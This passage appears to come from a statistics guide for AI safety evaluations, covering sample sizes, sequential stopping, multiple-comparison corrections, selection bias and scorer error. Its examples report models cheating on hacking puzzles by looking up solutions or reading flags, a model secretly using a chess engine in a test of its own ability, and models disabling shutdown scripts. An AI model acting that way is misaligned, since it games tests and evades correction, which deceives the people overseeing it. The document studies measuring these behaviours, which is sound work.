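|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,107 | 1,107 |
| 10 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 |

Using ten runs per scenario reduces the number of scenarios needed by almost 90% and adds only 15% to the total number of runs, which is worthwhile if scenarios take a long time to write. The design in the last row needs a few more scenarios than the formula gives, because with 40 clusters the correct multiplier is slightly above 1.96.

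A claim that an update did not raise the rate usually takes more runs than a claim that it did. Detecting a doubling from 3% to 6% takes 750 runs per version. A non-inferiority test, which checks that any increase is smaller than a chosen margin, uses the same formula, but d becomes the margin minus the true increase, and the factor is 6.18 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. If both versions have a true rate of 3%, a margin of two percentage points takes 900 runs per version and a margin of one point takes 3,600. If the new version's true rate is 3.5%, a one-point margin leaves a d of only half a point, and the test takes about 15,500 runs per version.

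### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

The study in the opening example, with 100 runs per condition and true rates of 2% and 4%, will rarely find a significant difference. With the pooled z-test, significance requires at least 4 occurrences in one condition against 0 in the other, 7 against 1, 9 against 2 or 10 against 3. Every significant result therefore shows a difference of at least four percentage points, twice the true difference.

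Weighting each possible pair of counts by its probability shows that about 11% of studies find a significant difference. The average difference in these studies is 5.8 points, nearly three times the true difference. In about two thirds of them, one condition has no occurrences, so the risk ratio is infinite. In about 2% of them, the condition with the lower true rate appears to be worse.

This Python code makes the calculation for any pair of rates:

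```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binom, norm

def runs_needed(p1, p2, alpha=0.05, power=0.80):
    z = norm.ppf(1 - alpha / 2) + norm.ppf(power)
    return z**2 * (p1 * (1 - p1) + p2 * (1 - p2)) / (p1 - p2) ** 2

def significant_results(p1, p2, n):
    k = np.arange(n + 1)
    prob = np.outer(binom.pmf(k, n, p1), binom.pmf(k, n, p2))
    diff = np.abs(k[:, None] - k[None, :]) / n
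    pooled = (k[:, None] + k[None, :]) / (2 * n)
    sig = diff > 1.96 * np.sqrt(2 * pooled * (1 - pooled) / n)
    power = prob[sig].sum()
    return power, (prob * diff)[sig].sum() / power

print(runs_needed(0.02, 0.04))               # about 1,138
print(significant_results(0.02, 0.04, 100))  # about 0.114 and 0.058
```

Gelman and Carlin define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true difference. If the true rates are 2% and 4%, the ratio is about 2.2 with 200 runs per condition, 1.5 with 500 and 1.12 with 1,140. They find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%.

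In one survey of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the others 48% (p = 0.015). Earlier research suggested that any true difference was well below one percentage point. Even if the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from a survey that size would overstate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

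*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the exaggeration ratio helps little in designing studies or interpreting results, and that measures such as the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant, are preferable. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman himself has since said he would not use the method in practice. The critical effect size has the advantage of requiring no guess about the true difference. In the 100-run study it is four points, so if the true difference is smaller than that, any significant result must exaggerate it.

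### Looking at the results before the end

Runs arrive one at a time, so it is tempting to check the p-value along the way and stop once it drops below 0.05. According to *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, researchers often see adding participants and testing again as a legitimate way to increase power. But every extra test is another chance of a false positive. Pocock calculated how quickly these chances add up when two treatments are equally good, and how strict each test has to be to keep the overall rate at 5%:

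| Equally spaced looks | False-positive rate if each test uses 0.05 | Level at each look that keeps the overall rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.0221 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Someone who keeps testing without limit is certain to find a significant difference eventually.

Pocock illustrates the correction with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other (p ≈ 0.04). This difference would have been significant in a single planned test, but with five looks, each test required p below 0.0158, so Pocock describes the result as "interesting but inconclusive."

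Stopping rules can also bias the estimate of a single rate. Suppose a model's true rate is 3%, and a team stops at the first occurrence and divides 1 by the number of runs. The average estimate over many such studies is 10.8%, because the studies that stop early produce very high rates.

### Group-sequential limits

A group-sequential design fixes in advance the number of looks at the data and a threshold for each look that is stricter than an ordinary single test's. Pocock's limits use the same threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming limits start very strict and relax as data accumulate, because the threshold for z is proportional to 1/√(share of runs completed). With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming significance levels are about 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0084, 0.023 and 0.041, so the final threshold is close to that of an ordinary test.

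The cost is a larger maximum number of runs, but studies that stop early usually save more than that. For 2% against 4% with 80% power, the standard calculations give:

| Plan | Maximum runs per condition | Average if the true rates are 2% and 4% |
|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| Five looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 1,170 | about 930 |
| Five looks, Pocock | 1,400 | about 910 |

If the rates are equal, the study nearly always continues to the maximum number of runs, so O'Brien–Fleming limits are the better default for a team unsure whether any difference exists. In medicine, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* describes a trial with two planned interim analyses using these limits, which raised the number of patients only from 546 to 560.

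The looks do not have to be equally spaced. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that a trial can change the number and timing of its looks if it specifies a spending function in advance. This function sets how much of the permitted 5% false-positive risk the trial may have used by each stage. The method suits agent tests, where crashes and slow runs make a fixed schedule hard to keep.

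Early looks at rare behavior need exact tests because so few occurrences are expected by then. With five looks and a rate of 2%, the first look under the O'Brien–Fleming plan comes after 234 runs per condition, when fewer than five occurrences are expected. A study that stops early will also exaggerate the difference. At Pocock's first look, after 280 runs per condition, the observed difference has to be about 3.5 percentage points to be significant, although the true difference is 2 points.

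### Intervals that stay valid at any stopping time

Unlike a group-sequential plan, a confidence sequence doesn't require a maximum number of runs. It gives a new interval after every run, and the probability that any of these intervals ever misses the true rate is at most 5%, so the team can stop whenever it likes, for any reason. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain that an ordinary 95% interval guarantees its coverage only at a number of runs fixed in advance.

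*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version. After n runs, the interval is the observed rate plus or minus

b_n = √( ln(2/δ_n) / (2n) ), where δ_n = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

The 5% error is split into shares δ_n, one for each possible sample size n. For rare behavior, the formula requires far more runs than necessary because it allows for the largest variance any rate could have, which occurs at 50%. After 1,000 runs the margin is 9.5 percentage points, and narrowing it to one point takes about 139,000 runs.

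An interval based on the binomial formula is much narrower. After k occurrences in n runs, it contains every rate p for which

P(k) > 0.05 / (n + 1)

where P(k) is the binomial probability of exactly k occurrences. For 3 occurrences in 100 runs, this gives 0.15% to 13.0%, compared with 1.0% to 8.5% for the Wilson interval. A margin of about one point at a rate of 3% takes roughly 4,700 runs, four times as many as a study with a fixed size. That is the price of being able to stop at any time.

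Comparing two conditions works in a similar way. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) describes a test that keeps a running score of the evidence. Suppose the team wants to detect 2% in condition A against 4% in condition B. It makes runs in pairs, one per condition, and starts with a score of 1. After each pair, it multiplies the score by the probability of that outcome under rates of 2% and 4%, divided by its probability if both rates were 3%:

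| Outcome of the pair | Multiply the score by |
|---|---|
| Neither run shows the behavior | 0.9999 |
| Only B | 1.347 |
| Only A | 0.660 |
| Both | 0.889 |

If the two rates are equal, the probability that the score ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. A second score with A and B swapped tests for a difference in the opposite direction, so stopping when either score reaches 40 keeps the probability of a false positive to at most 5%.

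If the true rates are 2% and 4%, the test needs about 1,100 pairs on average, close to the fixed-size study's 1,140. But the number varies widely, and about one study in five would need more than 1,500. In the paper's simulations, when the test had no advance information about the size of the difference, the average number of observations it needed was also very similar to what Fisher's test requires. A follow-up, *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022), provides confidence sequences for the difference and the ratio of two rates.

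Some Bayesians see no need for any of this. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends stopping an evaluation once the credible interval is narrow enough, and argues that Bayesian conclusions are valid whatever the stopping rule, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data. This is true of the posterior, but it doesn't limit how often a team that stops at a convenient moment will announce a false difference. A precision rule can also end a study before a rare behavior appears. A team with a uniform prior that stops when its 95% credible interval is less than five percentage points wide will stop after 71 runs if it has seen no occurrences. At a true rate of 3%, about 12% of studies will end this way and report zero occurrences.

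### When runs are expensive

The numbers in these tables are affordable when a run is a single short answer. An agent task can take hours. If each run costs $10, a comparison of 2% with 4% costs about $23,000, and one of 2% with 3% costs about $76,000. Several changes to the design can reduce the bill:

- **Reuse a large baseline.** If thousands of earlier runs have already established one rate precisely, only the new condition needs runs. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% then takes about 750 runs in total instead of 2,280. The old runs must use the same model version, settings and scoring rule.
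- **Start close to the decision.** A team can save the environment just before the shutdown warning and begin many runs from there. This measures the rate among runs that reach the warning, and runs from the same saved state form a cluster.
- **Test where the behavior is more common.** Detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% takes about 200 runs per condition. The result applies only to the scenarios tested, so it does not show that the rate also doubles where the behavior is rare.

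Coupled sampling can also help when comparing closely related models. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model with later versions of itself by making the versions give identical answers as often as their probabilities allowed. Identical answers cancel out of the difference, so they need no scoring. Coupling the samples and skipping those scores reduced the resources needed for a comparison by 46% to 51% at the same precision. However, the answers had at most 768 tokens. Long agent runs would rarely match from beginning to end, so the saving would probably be much smaller.

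### What 20 runs can support

Sometimes a team can afford only 20 runs per condition. Lakens (2023), in *Sample Size Justification*, asks researchers to justify their sample size before they collect data, and a limited budget is a legitimate justification. The team should then state what differences in rate a study of that size could have detected.

Twenty runs can show that a behavior is possible, because a single well-documented case is enough, but 1 occurrence in 20 is consistent with rates from 0.1% to 25%. Twenty runs without an occurrence can rule out rates above 14%. Kaur proposes measuring such evidence by how strongly it favors one rate over another. By this measure, 0 in 20 favors a rate of 1% over 10% by a factor of 6.7, but over 2% by a factor of only 1.2.

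If a behavior never occurs in 20 runs of one condition, it must occur at least 5 times in 20 runs of the other for Fisher's exact test to find a significant difference. With a base rate of 2%, the test has 80% power only if the other condition's rate is at least about 37%. Twenty runs per condition are therefore enough to detect a prompt that triggers the behavior in nearly half of all runs, but not to show that one model is slightly safer than another or that an update made no difference.

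The 20 attempts also have to be separate. Kaur notes that an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has completed only one trial.

A team in this position could write: "The behavior occurred in 1 of 20 runs with the old prompt and 3 of 20 with the new one. With 20 runs per prompt, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, so it does not show whether the new prompt changed the rate."

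## Handling many models, conditions and prompts

Gray Swan's reward-hacking test ranks 20 models, which make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If all 20 models had the same true rate, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 9.5 false positives on average. The chance of at least one would be 92%, assuming the estimated rates are roughly normal with equal standard errors. Using several prompts and behaviors multiplies the comparisons. Five models make only 10 pairs, but comparing each pair under four prompts on three behaviors takes 120 tests.

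### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose a team tests whether an added instruction changes the rate at which eight models disable a shutdown script. It makes separate runs for each model and gets eight p-values. Six are below 0.05. The table sorts them and gives the limit that each of three corrections applies:

| Position i | p-value | Bonferroni: 0.05/8 | Holm: 0.05/(9 − i) | Benjamini–Hochberg: 0.05 × i/8 |
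|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Significant results** | 6 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 5 |

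The **Bonferroni correction** divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so eight tests at 0.05/8 keep it at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. *Etymologia* (2015) attributes the method to Olive Jean Dunn, although it is named after the mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni.

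**Holm** tests the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the limit after each significant result. The fourth p-value, 0.027, exceeds its limit of 0.0100, so the procedure stops and counts that result and all later ones as non-significant. The guarantee is the same as Bonferroni's. Suppose the null hypothesis is true for five of the eight models. At most three p-values can come before the first of those five, so its limit is at most 0.05/5. Each of the five has at most a 0.05/5 chance of falling within that limit, so the chance of any false positive is at most 5%.

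**Benjamini–Hochberg** works down from the largest p-value until it finds one within its limit, here 0.030 at position 5. It declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. This includes the result at position 4, even though its p-value of 0.027 is above its own limit. This is because eight tests with a threshold of 0.030 would produce at most 8 × 0.030 = 0.24 false positives on average, which is 4.8% of the five significant results. With a threshold of 0.027 and four significant results, the share would be 5.4%.

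Holm never yields fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity, but the gain in power is often small. In simulations of yes-or-no outcomes with sample sizes from 15 to 1,000, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Holm had 21.9% power to detect the best option and Bonferroni had 21.0%.

In Python, statsmodels makes all three corrections:

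```python
from statsmodels.stats.multitest import multipletests

p = [0.001, 0.006, 0.008, 0.027, 0.030, 0.040, 0.20, 0.60]
for method in ("bonferroni", "holm", "fdr_bh"):
    significant, adjusted, _, _ = multipletests(p, alpha=0.05, method=method)
    print(method, significant.sum(), adjusted.round(3))
```

The adjusted p-values it prints can be compared directly with 0.05.

A stricter significance threshold requires more runs, but the number of runs grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Telling 2% from 4% in a single test takes 1,140 runs per condition. With a Bonferroni correction, it takes about 1,690 per condition for each of 5 tests, 2,170 for each of 20 and 2,920 for each of 190.

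### Which error rate to control

Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If a team screens 400 prompts at a false discovery rate of 10% and flags 40, it should expect about four of the 40 to be false positives. When no real differences exist, every significant result is a false positive and the two error rates are equal.

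Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argued in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* that the family-wise error rate matters when a single false positive is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. Their example was choosing one new treatment from those that beat a standard treatment. Claiming that one model is safer than the others is similar. They recommended the false discovery rate for screening, where a few false leads are acceptable but too many would burden the next phase of research.

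Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyzed a heart-attack trial that compared two drugs on 15 outcomes. The difference in deaths had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095. With the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/15 = 0.0033, only the three differences with smaller p-values are significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adds the difference in deaths, because its limit for the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.05 × 4/15 = 0.013. Since the choice of error standard can determine whether the data support a claim, a team should make that choice before it sees the results.

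Benjamini and Hochberg's proof assumes independent tests, but comparisons that share a baseline or a set of scenarios aren't independent. Later work extended the procedure to some kinds of dependence. For a small number of important claims, researchers can instead use Holm's method, which requires no assumption about dependence between tests.

### Which tests form a family

A correction for multiple testing covers a set of tests called a family. One way to define the family is to include every test that could have led to the same headline claim. If a team would announce "instruction reduces shutdown resistance" after a significant result in any of eight models, all eight tests belong in the family. The family also includes tests that the team ran but left out of the report.

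Splitting a family of tests weakens the correction for multiple comparisons. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) studied whether cues in a prompt change how often four models refuse requests in six languages. It applied the Holm correction separately to 24 tests on harmful prompts and 24 on benign ones. That is reasonable if the two sets answer different questions, but the chance of at least one false positive across all 48 tests can then reach 10%. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrected its word-level tests only within each comparison, not across its nine domains, and therefore called patterns across domains descriptive.

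A good family of tests can include negative controls, where no effect should appear. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) included such controls in a single family of its 16 main tests. Seven results were significant before Holm correction and six after, and the one that lost significance was a negative control.

If a team names a single main comparison in advance, that comparison needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The team can treat all other comparisons as exploratory and either correct them as a group or publish them as hypotheses for new studies to test.

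### The case against routine correction

Correction for multiple comparisons is usually criticized for making real differences harder to find. This matters in safety work, where a missed danger may be worse than a false alarm. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* makes the same point about airport metal detectors, where a false negative carries a serious risk.

The logic of multiple-comparison corrections is also odd. *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* objects that the same variable can be significant when researchers test five variables but not when they test 20. If a model disables a shutdown script more often after an update, it is hard to see why the evidence should weaken because the team also tested 19 other models.

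Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, rarely believe that a true difference is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting the direction or size of a difference wrong. They recommend a hierarchical model, which pulls noisy estimates toward the overall average, whereas a multiple-comparisons correction leaves each estimate unchanged and only widens its interval. In their example of a program for premature infants at eight sites, the effect was significant at seven sites without correction, five with Bonferroni and six with Benjamini–Hochberg.

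Correcting for multiple tests matters because readers rarely see a random selection of results. With enough tests, some results will be striking by chance, and those are the ones that reach the abstract. *Addressing Common Misuses and Pitfalls of P values in Biomedical Research* attributes part of the irreproducibility of cancer research to uncorrected tests on thousands of genetic features. If a team tests 20 models and picks out the updated one because it has the smallest p-value, the uncorrected p-value does not account for that selection, even though the other 19 tests do not change the evidence about the updated model.

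The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a hierarchical model also makes isolated extreme results less convincing. For a safety report, a sensible compromise is to publish every estimate with its ordinary interval and p-value, and add a corrected p-value for any result the text singles out. A reader who cared about one model before seeing the data can then use the uncorrected p-value. If a false alarm takes only a few more runs to check, the team can skip the correction during screening and do those runs.

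### The worst of 20 prompts

Selection distorts rates as well as p-values. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts with 50 runs each, and every prompt has a true rate of 3%. The chance that a particular prompt shows the behavior in 4 or more runs, or at least 8%, is 6.3%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.063)^20 ≈ 73%

The worst prompt's observed rate averages 8.2%, nearly three times the true rate. With 500 runs per prompt, it would average about 4.5%.

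The result for the best prompt is misleading in the other direction. Even if wording makes no difference, on average more than four of the 20 prompts would show no occurrences, and there is a 99% chance that at least one would. A team that tries 20 wordings will therefore almost certainly find one that appears to eliminate the behavior.

Researchers call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in small Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of test items. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 items not used for selection. The scores used for selection were 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. These were accuracy scores, but a team that tunes a safety prompt on a small set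 of scenarios faces the same problem.

### Fresh runs and the chess experiment

The cleanest remedy, as for any exploratory result, is to estimate the selected prompts' rates from fresh runs alone. If the behavior occurred in 4 of 50 initial runs of the worst of the 20 prompts and then in 7 of 200 fresh runs, the estimate is 7/200, or 3.5%, with a Wilson interval of 1.7% to 7.0%.

Fresh runs remove the bias, but the estimates are still noisy. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items and found that the estimated gain was correct on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

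Rerunning several prompts, not just the most extreme one, is also worthwhile. If one of the 20 prompts had a true rate of 10% and the others 3%, the 10% prompt would have the highest count outright in only 56% of studies.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, followed this approach in a November 2026 chess experiment, repeating a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays against a strong chess program. The prompt describes the test as a measure of "your ability to play chess," but a chess engine is available in the environment. Astra used the engine in 20 of 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang suspected that the model might count its tools as part of its ability, and added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Engine use fell to 0 of 5 games.

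Hoang then searched for a shorter wording. He tried 41 prompts three times each, chose the five most promising and ran each of them ten more times:

| Change to the prompt | Engine use in fresh games | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| "your ability" replaced with "your own reasoning" | 1/10 | 2% to 40% |
| Definition file: "Own reasoning." | 0/10 | 0% to 28% |
| Definition file: "Your own reasoning." | 0/10 | 0% to 28% |
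| Definition file: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0/10 | 0% to 28% |
| Definition file: "Your own knowledge." | 3/10 | 11% to 60% |

Three games per prompt are enough for a rough search but not for a conclusion. A prompt with a true engine-use rate of 50% will show no engine use in three games one time in eight. If all 41 prompts had that rate, about five would show none by chance, as many as Hoang selected.

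The fresh games rule out this explanation for most of the five. At a true rate of 50%, the chance of 0 in 10 is about one in a thousand. Even for the prompt with 1 in 10, a Fisher test against the original 20 in 20 gives a p-value of 0.0000007, or 0.00003 after multiplying by 41. So rewording the prompt clearly reduced engine use. Hoang deserves credit for running the fresh games and publishing all five results, including the 3 in 10.

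The fresh games don't show which of the five wordings is best. Fisher's test gives p = 0.21 for 0 in 10 against 3 in 10. The five wordings averaged 8% in the fresh games, and if each had a true rate of 8%, at least three would show 0 in 10 in 38% of such experiments. Anyone who picks one of the three prompts with no engine use and reports its rate as 0% is again selecting on the results, and needs another batch of games to estimate that rate.

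### Shrinking extreme estimates

When fresh runs are too expensive, a team can pull extreme rates toward the average, as the beta-binomial model did for the ten paraphrases. For x occurrences in n runs, an equivalent form of that estimate is

estimate = (x + κp̄) / (n + κ)

where p̄ is the average rate over all prompts. The constant κ acts like a number of extra runs at the average rate. *DIAG* (2026) uses this formula to avoid overreacting to question topics with few trials, and sets κ by hand. With enough prompts, a team can instead calculate it from the standard deviation τ of the true rates, as κ = p̄(1 − p̄)/τ² − 1.

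For 4 occurrences in 50 runs and an average of 3%, the result depends heavily on how much the prompts really differ:

| Standard deviation of the true rates | κ | Estimate for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 17 | 6.7% |
| 2 points | 72 | 5.1% |
| 1 point | 290 | 3.7% |
| 0 points | Infinite | 3.0% |

If the 20 observed rates vary no more than sampling noise would produce, the estimated τ will be close to zero and the worst prompt's estimated rate will shrink almost to the average. If they vary much more than that, its estimate will stay close to the observed 8%.

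Hu and Tang tested several rewritten instructions against each other on 16 items, then compared each winner's measured advantage over its rivals with its advantage on other items. The measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinkage reduced this average error to 0.6 points or less, but a single run gave only an imprecise estimate of how much to shrink.

Shrinkage assumes that the prompts are of the same kind. If 19 prompts are ordinary rewordings and the twentieth hints that the shutdown is a mistake, the average of the 19 is weak evidence about the twentieth, and shrinking its rate toward that average could hide a real danger. Researchers should settle any case that matters with fresh runs, which don't require this assumption.

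### Dreadnode's cheating study

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, with few runs of each, on 23 hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden text called a flag. The security company Dreadnode published the study, *Every Model Cheats*, in July 2026. Cheating included searching the web for a published solution and reading the flag directly from the test system. The researchers ran each model under three prompts: a baseline with no restriction on cheating, a standard prompt with an instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately, and a severe prompt with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure.

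According to the full paper, each model attempted each puzzle once under each prompt, so the study has 22 × 23 × 3 = 1,518 transcripts. A rate for one model under one prompt therefore comes from 23 runs.

The overall effect of the severe prompt is well supported. Models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs under the baseline prompt and in 8.5% under the severe one. By the paper's counts, 19 models tried to cheat on fewer puzzles under the severe prompt, three on the same number and none on more. If the prompt had no effect, the chance of all 19 changes going in the same direction would be about 4 in a million.

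The exceptions are much weaker. In a blog post about the study, Kouremetis (2026) wrote that four models "showed backfire effects where the prompt *increased* cheating." The paper bases this on cheated passes, puzzles that a model solved with some cheating. The table also gives the number of puzzles on which each model tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded:

| Model | Cheated passes: baseline, standard, severe | Puzzles with a cheating attempt: baseline, standard, severe |
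|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2, 3, 0 | 7, 16, 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1, 2, 0 | 12, 8, 6 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 0, 0, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3, 0, 3 | 12, 0, 10 |

Chance could easily produce all four patterns of cheated passes. The exact McNemar p-value is at least 0.5 for a rise from 0 to 2 and is 1 for a rise of a single puzzle. If a model averages two cheated passes whatever the prompt, there is a 39% chance that a second set of 23 runs will have more than the first. Even if a prompt halves the average from two to one, cheating will appear to increase in about 18% of comparisons. The study compares 22 models under two anti-cheating prompts with the baseline, and 13 of the models had three or fewer cheated passes at baseline, so a few of the 44 comparisons should show apparent increases by chance.

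The attempts also contradict the backfire reading for three of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to cheat less often under both anti-cheating prompts. Qwen3 Coder Next tried equally often under all three prompts, but two of its attempts passed under the severe prompt. Grok 4.20 never exceeded its baseline. It solved no puzzles under the standard prompt, with or without cheating, and the paper omits it from that condition in its per-puzzle results, so its zero there may reflect failed runs rather than obedience.

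Gemini 3 Flash is the one case worth pursuing, since its attempts rose from 7 puzzles to 16. Fisher's test gives p = 0.017. A paired test could give a p-value as low as 0.004, depending on how many puzzles had attempts in both conditions. Multiplying by the 44 comparisons raises even that value to 0.17, so the evidence does not yet establish an increase. Ten more runs per puzzle with this model, under the baseline and standard prompts, would take 460 runs and probably show whether the increase is real.

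### Rankings and ties

A ranking compares every model with every other, so the multiple-comparison problem applies to all the pairs. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with about 14,000 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. Safety tests usually have far fewer runs, so their rankings are likely to be less certain.

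Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe how to put an interval on a rank. The team tests every pair, applies Holm, and counts. If rank 1 is the lowest rate of misbehavior among M models, then

best possible rank = 1 + number of models with significantly lower rates

worst possible rank = M − number of models with significantly higher rates

Here is an invented example with five models, 500 independent runs each and pooled z-tests for the ten pairs:

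| Model | Occurrences | Rate | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0% | 1 to 2 |
| B | 8 | 1.6% | 1 to 3 |
| C | 20 | 4.0% | 2 to 4 |
| D | 27 | 5.4% | 3 to 4 |
| E | 60 | 12.0% | 5 |

The tests find no significant difference between A and B, B and C, or C and D. But A's rate is significantly lower than C's, so the models don't divide cleanly into groups. Reporting a range of ranks for each model avoids an arbitrary cutoff between groups.

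These ranges are meant to hold for all five models at once. A reader who had decided beforehand to look only at B needs to correct for only four comparisons. With that smaller correction, the difference between B and C (p = 0.021 before correction) is significant, and B's range narrows to 1–2. A published table should use the wider ranges, because its readers will look at whichever model stands out.

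A simple bootstrap of the ranks is less reliable than intervals from Holm-corrected tests. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) where some models were truly tied, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from Holm-corrected tests.

The unit of analysis also affects how clearly a benchmark separates models. With MMLU data on 15 models, treating every answer as independent separated the models almost perfectly. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the models' ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. In a safety benchmark, the unit that corresponds to a subject is the scenario.

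In very large studies, even tiny differences become statistically significant. To avoid ranking models on such differences, a team can choose a margin in advance and test whether one model's rate is lower than another's by more than that margin. Models whose rates differ by less than the margin share a range of ranks.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models "unresolved" when the interval for their difference, corrected for all pairs, includes zero. "Unresolved" is better than "tied" because claiming that two rates are practically equal requires an equivalence test. An accurate summary of the invented study would be: "Models A and B had the lowest observed rates (1.0% and 1.6%), but their order is unresolved. Model E had the highest observed rate (12.0%), significantly higher than all the others after correction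 for ten comparisons."

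## Correcting for scoring errors

The calculations so far assume that the scorer marks every run correctly. When a behavior is rare, a scorer that is right 98% of the time can produce more false alarms than true detections. A team can correct the rate with hand-labeled runs, but the precision of the corrected rate often depends more on the number of labels than on the total number of runs.

### Why an accurate scorer can ruin a low rate

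Two numbers describe a scorer's errors. **Sensitivity** is the rate at which the scorer flags runs with the behavior. **Specificity** is the rate at which it leaves runs without the behavior unflagged. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.

Suppose the true rate is 1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 98%. On average, 10,000 runs then divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
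|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the behavior | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean runs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The scorer is right in 97.9% of runs, but the observed rate is 2.9% when the true rate is 1%, and 69% of the flagged runs are false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a scorer that never flagged anything would be right in 99% of runs.

In general, if p is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the expected observed rate q is

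q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

If the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured rate q rises only from 2.88% to 3.76%, an increase of 31%, because the number of false alarms barely changes. False alarms also add noise. Detecting this doubling takes about 6,500 runs per condition, compared with 2,320 with a perfect scorer.

Rarer behaviors require higher specificity. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. Their rule of thumb is to correct the estimate once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the observed rate.

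In practice, corrections can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model labeled 12.8% of UK police incident logs as containing evidence of substance misuse. The adjusted estimate after human review was 5.0%, although only one person did the review.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

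p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 1.0%, which matches the true rate. The numerator is the observed rate minus the false-positive rate. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that flags clean runs as often as runs with the behavior. At 0 the correction is undefined, because the flags carry no information about the true rate.

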